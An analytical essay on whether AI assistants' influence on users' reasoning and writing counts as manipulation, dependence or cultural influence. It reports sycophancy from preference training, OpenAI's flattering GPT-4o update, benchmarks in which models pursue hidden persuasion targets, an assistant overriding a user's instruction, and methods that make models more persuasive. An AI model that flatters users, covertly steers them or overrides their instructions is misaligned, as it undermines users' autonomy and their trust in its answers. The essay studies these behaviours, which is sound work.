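# Whether AI Assistants' Influence on Users' Reasoning and Writing Is Manipulation, Dependence or Ordinary Cultural Influence

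## The question and four cases

An AI assistant is a chatbot or writing tool built on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People use assistants to get answers and advice and to draft their writing. In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Besides the answers they asked for, users can pick up an assistant's wording, the opinions in its responses and its ways of working through a problem.

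Critics of AI assistants' influence on users' reasoning and writing tend to call it manipulation or dependence. A common reply is that it is ordinary cultural influence, like that of books, teachers and friends. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much assistants change users' opinions or whether users' skills decline. But much of it comes from people using the three terms to answer different questions, sometimes without noticing.

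### How an assistant gets its habits

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. The model acquires a settled manner only in post-training, when the developer trains it to respond in ways that the developer or its human raters prefer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which developers use human judgements of responses to train a preference model (also called a reward model) to predict what people will like. The preference model's scores then guide further training of the assistant.

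Assistants are no longer trained only on human ratings. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, also trains on a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior", and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude uses the document to produce synthetic training data. Even so, Sharma and colleagues describe human feedback as central to post-training.

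The trouble with human feedback is that people like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when post-training makes it worse (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the recipe above). Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model endorses it before this training. Training re-weights each possible response in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score for that response and β is how hard the training pushes. For a gentle push, the change in the probability of agreement is approximately

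β × p(1 − p) × Δ

where Δ is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. If Δ is positive, agreement rises. Suppose p is 0.3, β is 1 and agreeing responses score half a point higher: agreement climbs from 30% to about 40%. If the model is already sure of the facts whatever the user believes, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is almost nothing to amplify.

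Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added pressure from a user with a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. They then scored the responses with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score, meaning Δ was positive, on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. That is a large minority, though the private reward models behind commercial assistants may differ.

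The preference model is also only a rough stand-in for the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such models for known biases and found that the model's choice conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. Three days later it began rolling the update back because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment, which attributed the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this signal had weakened the main one keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt before launch that something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive response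 from the small group of users who tried the update.

The same process can also produce verbal habits. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model, one with post-training and one without, continue thousands of medical abstracts. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the output of the version without post-training and 51.4 times in the other's. They then showed people pairs of abstracts similar in length and content, one of which used more of the words that post-training seemed to favour. People chose that one 52.4% of the time. The preference is very slight, and the two Llama versions differ in other ways besides human feedback, but Juzek and Ward suggest that training at scale can turn such a slight preference into a habit.

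### Why one developer's choices travel so far

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1. The company had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal that happened to score responses higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also reached users who had never selected Nerdy. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses produced without the Nerdy instructions, and GPT‑5.5, which OpenAI never offered with that personality, had the habit too.

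The goblins were harmless, but a political slant or bad relationship advice could spread the same way, and to many people. At the time of the GPT‑4o rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. They all started from one default personality, and the rollout that changed it had taken about two days. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI was announcing more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Earlier that year, OpenAI had put ChatGPT's monthly web visits and mobile sessions at six times those of the next largest AI app. Askell and Carlsmith write that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

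A newspaper columnist also reaches millions, but with a single text that everyone can read and answer. An assistant's habit appears in private conversations, worded differently each time. A user may well notice an odd word, as some ChatGPT users and OpenAI staff did with "goblin", but one person's conversations don't show how common it is elsewhere or where it comes from. Only counts across ChatGPT's traffic showed how steeply mentions of goblins had risen and that most of them came from the Nerdy setting.

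A shared source also doesn't always push people the same way. An assistant's favourite word pushes everybody towards that word, but its sycophancy tends to reflect each user's existing views. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters who like agreement can reward opposite responses to users on opposite sides of an issue. A sycophantic assistant might therefore leave a population exactly as divided as before, with each person a little surer of their view.

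### Three labels for three questions

Manipulation is influence that is objectionable because of what it does to a person's thinking, though philosophers disagree about exactly what that is. Askell and Carlsmith describe it as influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". To tell whether an influence is manipulative, one has to look at what the person saw, what someone hid, and whether the person got reasons they could assess. One point of disagreement is whether someone must have intended the effect. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion, a broader notion, as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, a definition that deliberately omits intent. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never set out to convince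 him of that.

A person is epistemically dependent on a source when they rely on it for beliefs or judgements that they do not or cannot check themselves. This can happen even when the source uses no improper methods. A patient depends on an honest doctor as much as on a dishonest one, but has more to lose with the dishonest one. That is why Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it, and do not tell Claude to prevent reliance in general.

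Cultural influence is the spread of words, habits and ideas through a population by imitation, teaching and conversation. A single user's story cannot establish it. That requires evidence about many people, including some who never used an assistant but picked up a word or idea from a colleague who had.

The labels answer different questions, so one influence can fit all of them. A company might secretly slant its writing tool towards a policy it favours. If its users have stopped drafting without the tool and the policy's slogans spread from them to their friends, the hidden slant is manipulation, the users' reliance is dependence and the spread of the slogans is cultural influence. In a different case, a tourist asks an assistant whether a museum opens on Mondays, checks the museum's own page and changes her plans. The assistant has influenced her, but none of the labels applies.

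Adding "ordinary" to "cultural influence" turns a description into a judgment that the influence is familiar and therefore acceptable. But propaganda also spreads through imitation and conversation, so showing that an assistant's phrases spread the way slang does is not enough to show that their influence is acceptable.

### Four cases

In Case 1, the borrowed phrases, a researcher who drafts with an assistant starts to use "nuanced" and "underscore" in emails she types herself, and later in meetings. Nobody at the developer wanted this. She doesn't remember where she got the words. Two of her colleagues now use them too.

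In case 2, the slanted autocomplete, a student is writing an essay on whether his city should charge drivers to enter the centre. His writing tool suggests ways to finish his sentences, and someone, perhaps the developer or a paying client, has set the suggestions to favour the charge. He accepts some and rejects others. His essay ends up more favourable to the charge than he had planned, and a week later his own opinion is more favourable too. He read every word before accepting it, and some of the suggested arguments were good, but he didn't know that the tool would never have suggested arguments against the charge.

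Case 3, the scripted messages, is based on real conversations. Sharma and colleagues used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In one cluster, users asked the assistant for the exact wording of their romantic messages, including the emojis, and for when to send them ("wait 3-4 hours"), over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Visible signs that users had acted against their own values in this way were rare, at 0.018% of conversations, but people who regret a message have no particular reason to go back and tell the assistant. The messages also involve a recipient, who thinks the sender wrote them.

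Case 4 is the constant check. A manager forms a view of a contract, or of whether a friend's remark was rude, but doesn't trust it until she has checked with the assistant, which usually agrees with her. Sharma and colleagues found much more extreme versions of this, in which users asked "should I shower or eat first" and worried about running into message limits. If the manager tells the assistant what she thinks before asking, and the assistant is sycophantic, its agreement will feel like confirmation every time but will be poor evidence that she was right.

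### Autonomy, and what hangs on the label

All four cases raise a worry about autonomy, defined here as governing one's own beliefs, values and actions. Epistemic autonomy is autonomy over beliefs. Theories differ on what makes a belief or value a person's own, but under this definition a person can rely on help and still be autonomous. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who gains GPS and loses the ability to steer by the stars. The navigator has lost a skill but, in their view, has no less control over his or her own life.

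Another example from Sharma and colleagues shows that an assistant can affect a person's beliefs, values and actions separately. Someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might leave them believing that the forest is scrubland. It might leave the facts alone but pressure them, without their noticing, to rank economic need above conservation. Or it might leave both their beliefs and their values intact, but draft a public comment for them that expresses neither. Sharma and colleagues count all three as disempowerment. Autonomy in the working sense differs slightly, because people who govern their own beliefs can still hold false ones.

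The choice of label matters because each one implies that a different party is responsible. Calling something manipulation accuses somebody, and in the GPT‑4o episode it is hard to say whom. OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up clicks, users clicked on what pleased them, and the model learned to flatter them, which OpenAI says it never intended. If manipulation requires someone who aims to manipulate, OpenAI can be accused only of carelessness, but if it requires only a method that gets round people's judgement, the episode may count as manipulation.

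Dependence can arise without anyone being at fault. It raises questions about design, such as whether a tool should ask users for their own view first, or show its sources so that they can check. If an effect is purely cultural, no individual may have a complaint, and any remedy would have to work on the population as a whole, for instance through more assistants with different habits.

Regulators have to make this choice more precisely, because a rule against manipulation must name a method that an inspector could recognise. The rule should be narrow enough to exclude ordinary persuasive essays, but broad enough to cover someone who pays to slant an autocomplete tool's suggestions and then calls the result ordinary cultural influence.

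The labels suggest different actions for users. A writer who minds having picked up the word "nuanced" from an assistant can delete it. Someone who suspects a slant needs to find out who set up the suggestions and look for the arguments that never appeared. Someone who suspects dependence can stop using the assistant for a week and see which judgements they are still willing to make alone.

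## What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which changes people's minds by giving them reasons, and coercion, which uses threats. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion by AI as output likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Coercion leaves people's reasoning alone and removes all but one of their acceptable options.

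Many kinds of influence are neither arguments nor threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. It lists ten tactics he might try, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making her doubt her own judgement. Most people would call most of these manipulative. But wearing a suit to a job interview is also neither an argument nor a threat, and hardly anyone would call that manipulative. A good definition would include Irving's tactics and exclude the suit, and each of the five main proposed definitions has trouble with one or the other.

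### Five accounts

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is either far too narrow or too broad. If it means influence that works without any deliberation, as people (probably wrongly) imagine subliminal advertising does, it excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still deliberates under each of them. If it means any non-rational influence, it includes the interview suit and graphic smoking warnings that tell smokers nothing new. The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a subtler version, in which the manipulator interferes with the target's reasoning without bypassing it, so that the person fails to respond properly to the reasons they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone then has to decide which reasons count. For example, a guilt trip that gets Tonya to visit a lonely uncle may lead her away from what is best for her and towards what she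 morally ought to do.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as trickery. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Iago does all of this to Othello. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls this the most influential account of manipulation. Its supporters disagree about whether to apply the manipulator's own standards or the correct ones. Someone who sincerely believes in a quack cure and frightens a patient into taking it is manipulative by the correct standards but not by their own. An AI model's own standards are hard to apply, because it's unclear whether a model regards anything as faulty.

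Nagging is the best counterexample to the view that manipulation is trickery. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times tricks nobody. Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, widens the account by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state or an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own better judgement. On this view, the parent who gives in knows better and buys the phone anyway. But a parent might correctly judge that a month of peace is worth the price of the phone. That parent has made no mistake, and the nagging still looks manipulative.

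Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator acts intentionally, the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it, and the influence exploits a weakness in how the target makes decisions. This definition suits software well, and AI researchers still use versions of it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. But the definition has trouble with guilt trips and nagging, which are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a nagging teenager's intention is plain too. Secrecy alone would also make the definition too broad. People pick up a friend's accent without noticing, and only the condition about exploiting a weakness keeps that from counting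 as manipulation.

If the trouble cases all involve pressure, manipulation might be pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug he isn't convinced he needs because his doctor would be upset if he refused. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail also fit this account, but it leaves out Iago's planting of the handkerchief, which puts no pressure on Othello. Most defenders of the account therefore claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Others define manipulation as trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation.

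On Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method used reveals any reason to do so. A car salesman who would as happily use a genuine safety record as a fake countdown clock, whichever closes the sale, fits this description even when he uses the safety record. The account covers both trickery and pressure, but it also seems to cover wearing a suit to a job interview, since the candidate wants the job and probably never asks whether her suit is a reason to hire her.

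Some philosophers conclude that no definition of manipulation will work. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats it as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, that an influence can have to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill advises identifying the feature that provoked the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable.

### The four cases

The table below applies the accounts to the four cases, on the assumption that someone slanted the autocomplete on purpose and that the manager's assistant is sycophantic. For the scripted messages, the entries concern the influence on the recipient rather than the sender, because the sender asked for the wording and could read it.

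| Account | Borrowed phrases | Slanted autocomplete | Scripted messages | Constant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Only on the loosest reading | Yes: he reasons from a rigged selection | Doubtful | Partly: agreement replaces her own checking |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if he takes the suggestions for a fair sample | Yes: a false belief about who wrote them | In effect, but perhaps nobody attempted it |
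| Hidden influence exploiting a weakness | Hidden, but exploits nothing | Yes | Hidden, but the weakness is unclear | In effect, but intent may be missing |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Carelessness about reasons | No: nobody wanted the result | Probably | Depends on the sender | Yes, if software or its developer can be careless |

On almost every account of manipulation, the borrowed phrases are not manipulative. The researcher never deliberated about the word "nuanced", so her case does count as manipulation on the loosest version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason. But on that version, wearing a suit to an interview is manipulative too.

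The slanted autocomplete fails nearly every test, even though the student read every suggestion and some were good arguments. It steers the student by choosing which suggestions to show, and it can do so with honest sentences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

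With the scripted messages, the most likely manipulator is the user, because the recipient believes the sender chose the words and the timing without help. How bad this is depends on what people expect of courtship. Sarah Buss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks that romance often involves manipulation and may even require it, and that much of this manipulation is harmless. A recipient might accept a little help with phrasing but still mind learning that the sender went through a hundred exchanges with an assistant to produce the messages.

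Whether the autocomplete tool is manipulative depends largely on whether its influence is hidden. If the tool carried a notice that its suggestions favoured the charge, the influence would no longer be hidden and the student would no longer take the suggestions for a fair sample. Under two of the accounts, the tool would then not be manipulative. But the student might still end up with only one side's arguments, so someone who defines manipulation as subverting reason could still object.

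It is less obvious what a user has to be unaware of for an influence to be covert. Carroll and colleagues list several candidates: how the system decides, how its developer trained it, or that it is operating at all. Hardly anyone understands the first two, so if either is enough, nearly all AI influence is covert. A reading on which text the user can see is never covert is too strict, as an experiment in Yang (2026), *When History Overrides Intent*, shows. In one condition, the assistant relied on earlier conversations to override the user's current instruction and wrote a letter suspending an arrangement instead of cancelling it. Although all participants could see the letter's wording, 75.0% sent it, including 11 who reported afterwards that they had meant to cancel.

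When a manager constantly checks with her AI assistant, whether its influence is manipulative depends on intent. Because she likes agreement, she becomes surer than she should be without noticing. If a colleague did this to her on purpose, it would be manipulation under several accounts, but her assistant may have no purpose at all.

### Whether software can manipulate without meaning to

Even among people, manipulation may not need a conscious plan. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim at a result and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intends this. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, software may not need conscious intent to manipulate its users either.

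People who think manipulation requires intent can define intent without mentioning a mind. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One proposed test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adjusts to keep its influence. Suppose an assistant flatters most users but is blunt with a user who distrusts flattery, and wins that user's approval just as reliably. That would look like planning for approval, whereas flattering everyone alike would look more like a habit. Researchers have not agreed on such a test, and some versions require access to a model's internal picture of the world, which is rarely available. How intent is defined also affects law, since the EU's ban on manipulative techniques uses the word "purposefully", which *Strengthening the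 EU AI Act* (2023) interprets in terms of intent.

Another way to define manipulation is by incentives alone, without requiring intent. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. They draw a causal diagram of the training set-up and look for a path from the system's action, through some state of the user, to the reward. For an assistant trained on ratings, a response could affect the user's mood, which would affect the rating and therefore the reward. In the sycophancy formula, Δ, the extra score for agreeing, measures this kind of incentive. Ginis and Klein, in a 2026 opinion piece for the newspaper *De Standaard*, call the influence of assistants trained to be agreeable "social engineering without intent".

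Incentives explain a lot about where manipulation comes from, but they are a poor way to define it. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. It can also manipulate without an incentive, for example by imitating a manipulative character from a novel in its training data. And some incentives to change people are welcome, such as when a program is rewarded for ordering maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, which involves changing what they believe about maths.

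A different response is to treat the developer as the manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that software could count as manipulative if its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This fits the GPT‑4o episode fairly well, as OpenAI released the update despite some testers' doubts, and it fits the slanted autocomplete even better. But it can't be the whole answer, because judging whether a developer was careless about manipulation requires already being able to recognise a manipulative influence, and the developer's state of mind doesn't help with that. Carroll and colleagues, who do define intent for machines, add that designers remain responsible regardless of what intent is attributed to the machine.

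El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effect, so no one has to look inside the model. A manipulative output is likely to convince people, does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to worsen the way they make decisions. Under this definition, an innocent error can count as manipulation. If an assistant confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine, its answer may convince the user, misrepresent the facts and lead to a worse decision, yet most people would call it a mistake.

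Combining the answers works better than choosing one. If an influence exploits a weakness in users' judgement and training systematically rewarded it, it seems fair to call it manipulation and hold the developer responsible, even if nobody planned it. On this view, the GPT‑4o flattery is manipulation, but a single wrong dose isn't. The word "nuanced" doesn't count either, although training may also have rewarded it, because it doesn't exploit a weakness in anyone's judgement. Anyone who reserves "manipulation" for deliberate acts can follow the philosopher Sven Nyholm and call such influences "manipulation-like", though the complaint against the developer would be much the same.

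### Trust without a lie

El-Sayed and colleagues also list six mechanisms by which AI systems persuade: trust and rapport, human-like presentation, personalisation, deception, openly manipulative strategies such as threats, and changes to how choices are presented, such as cherry-picked options. Some of these do little harm in themselves. Personalisation, for example, can help an assistant that knows a user has had burnout give better reasons for taking a break. Trust carries more risk, because it makes people more receptive to bad arguments as well as good ones.

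Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that assistants can gain unearned trust without anyone lying. The argument starts from epistemic vigilance, Dan Sperber and colleagues' term for the checks people run on what others tell them. People look for signs of incompetence, ill will or a hidden motive, and provisionally accept what they hear if they find none. Between humans, signs of competence and goodwill are informative because they take effort or time. Someone who talks fluently about tax law has usually had to learn some, and someone who patiently helps a stranger gives up time to do it.

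A language model produces fluent text whether or not the content is true. It never tires of helping, and it has nothing to gain from being believed. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". They are honest because the system really has them, and non-signals because they don't indicate what they would in a person. The user checks for anything suspicious, finds nothing, and accepts more than the evidence supports.

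People learned long ago to ignore signals that take little effort to produce, such as the slogan "the best coffee in town". Maynard argues that such signals are harder to ignore when they come from an AI assistant. Anyone can see that the slogan took no effort and that the café wants to sell coffee, whereas an assistant's answer appears to have taken effort, deals with the user's own situation and has no visible motive.

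The premise that people treat fluency as a sign of truth has solid support. Maynard cites experiments in which fluent wording swayed people who knew enough to recognize a statement as false, and others in which the effect persisted despite explicit warnings. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers who had no information about a text's origins gave fluent false texts an average score of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = .43). So those readers could not tell the two apart, but that doesn't prove that fluency misled them.

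The claim that a model risks nothing by the signals it gives is true of a single answer. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) uses this claim to answer the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who argues that people are hard to fool. On this view, Mercier is right about human speakers, because confident people damage their reputations when they are wrong. A model trained to please its readers sounds just as confident without that risk. But companies do have reputations, and OpenAI started withdrawing its flattering update within days. That kind of accountability works on faults that many users notice, but does little about one wrong answer in a private chat.

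The argument's weakest premise is the model's apparent disinterest. The model has no stake in being believed, but its developer may profit when users come back, as Maynard acknowledges. If a client has paid to slant the suggestions, as in the autocomplete case, the appearance of disinterest is false, and the influence is ordinary deception that needs no special category.

People can also become more vigilant. They learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century, and they may learn to discount a chatbot's polish. Maynard expects the effect to be weaker when users have been warned, know the subject, compare sources, face an important decision or repeatedly catch the assistant in errors. But many errors go unnoticed, so users can't learn from them. Maynard presents the argument as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested the whole of it directly.

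Maynard says that if the hypothesis is right, the influence is still not manipulative, and attributes the problem to a mismatch between the assistant and the checks people run on what they are told. That seems right for an accurate assistant that nobody has trained to exploit the mismatch. Its users end up with true beliefs held for poor reasons, which is a worry about dependence. Maynard lists sycophancy among the ways assistants get past these checks, along with fluency, warmth from an assistant with nothing at stake, and users' habit of asking the assistant whether an argument is any good. But sycophancy is harder to excuse than fluency because it pushes users towards a particular conclusion (their own), and developers now know that training can reward it.

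### Tactics in a transcript

A developer that wants to avoid manipulation has to detect it first. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, with 1,000 scenarios divided equally between emotional support, rules with unclear boundaries, civic questions, shopping and life planning. In each scenario, the tested model plays the assistant in a four-turn conversation, and GPT‑4o plays a user with a set personality and weaknesses. Before each reply, the assistant writes down its reasoning, which the user doesn't see.

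Another version of GPT‑4o then reads the reasoning and the replies and scores 15 strategies from 0 to 10, for a total out of 150. Six of the strategies distort information, for example by inventing facts or claiming false authority. Five work on emotions, for example through flattery, false urgency or emotional blackmail. The other four are tactical, such as bluffing or posing as neutral while steering. Because the judge looks for tactics that the assistant planned in its reasoning and carried out in its reply, the scores come close to measuring intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

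Yue and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2023 and 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30, and each scored significantly higher than all of the other nine. Building trust through flattery and excessive empathy was among the most common strategies. Two other strategies, flatly denying what the user remembered and sticking to an error after the user had exposed it, never appeared in 13,000 dialogues.

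These scores don't measure how often an assistant manipulates people in everyday use. Each assistant received a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses, with instructions never to mention the target. The judge had instructions to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the assistant planned it, and not to give zeros lightly. Human annotators disagreed widely, with some giving totals anywhere from 0 to 120. After standardisation, their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459, so the two shared only about a fifth of their variation (0.459² ≈ 0.21).

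The benchmark also reports whether the tactics worked. The judge rated how well each simulated user kept an independent view, and this resistance correlated at about −0.89 with the manipulation score across 65 averages, one for each combination of model and scenario type. The correlation is very weak evidence of how real people would respond, because the simulated user's instructions gave it a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted a weakness, and the same judge produced both scores.

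*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read one-sided information cards. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them one way on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive anyone in the other.

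On public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions' influence, despite the gap in their use of cues. Results differed on the other topics. On investments, the model instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already held, but no better at reversing them. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version did.

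A guilt trip in a transcript doesn't show that the user felt guilty or that guilt influenced them. A changed mind doesn't show manipulation either, because the same conversation may have contained good arguments. The transcript still matters. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the outcome from harm in the process, and on their view an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. The EU's ban is narrower and requires significant harm or the likelihood of it. A developer checking a model before release can assess only the process, because the people it might harm haven't used it yet.

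## How far assistants change opinions, and by what means

In most experiments that measure how far people's opinions move after they use an assistant, the researchers have set up the assistant to push in a chosen direction. A large shift in these experiments shows how far an assistant could move opinions for someone who wants to promote a cause, but not how an ordinary assistant affects someone who asks it about tax reform. A few studies have used assistants more or less as their developers made them, with more mixed results.

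### Slanted autocomplete

Experiments have studied situations close to that of the student in case 2, whose writing tool favours charging drivers. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. They were twice as likely as people who wrote unaided to take that side in their paragraph, and significantly more likely to say they held that view.

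*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting data. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others had a tool in which GPT‑3.5 suggested continuations of about 24 words, all favouring the tests, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third group had no tool but read a list of GPT‑3.5's arguments before writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the position in its suggestions, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

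An average shift of half a point is large for one short essay. It is what we would see if half the users moved one step along the scale, say from 3 ("not sure") to 4, and the rest didn't move.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance so they could measure how each person's views changed. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT‑4 made suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who used the tool again moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote without it did not shift. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the tool suggested adding that it should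 be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Many people sincerely make that argument, and a writer could accept it for good reasons.

Roughly three-quarters of participants with AI support called the slanted suggestions "reasonable and balanced", as Science News reports, and most denied that the tool had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

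This suggests that in case 2, the student's opinion might move just as far even if a notice disclosed the influence. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that the team wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestions to do any good.

The proposed explanation is that people come to believe what they have helped to write. Older psychological research found that changing what people write can change what they think, and Williams-Ceci lists three ways this might happen. People may adjust their opinion to match the essay because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from what they wrote. Or the arguments for one side may come to mind more easily afterwards. If the student in case 2 infers his opinion from his essay, he is mistaking the tool's contribution for evidence of his own view, a mistake he would be unlikely to make with a leaflet.

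The weaker effect of the list supports this explanation. However, about 30% of the tool's users in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. They may have put the tool's points into their own words or remembered them. A list is also easier to skim than a phrase that appears while one is writing a sentence, so the tool may have had a stronger effect partly because people paid more attention to it. Williams-Ceci says that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. They also measured only short-term effects, so it's unclear whether the shift lasts.

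### Models with instructions to persuade

An assistant can also argue openly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

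A conversation with GPT‑4o moved opinions by about nine points, whereas a 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6.1. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Personalisation, in which a model tailors its arguments to what it knows about someone, made little difference here, though it is a common worry about AI persuasion. Giving the model information about the user added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Post-training and instructions mattered more, as the table shows.

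| What changed | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 (March 2025 GPT‑4o) |
| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 | Higher, if post-training is the same |
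| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |

The reward model works much like the ones developers use in post-training, except that it predicts how far a reply will change the user's mind. At each turn the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. With this addition, a small open model (Llama 3.1 8B) became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT‑4o, so a campaign group could reach that level of persuasiveness without a leading laboratory's help or permission.

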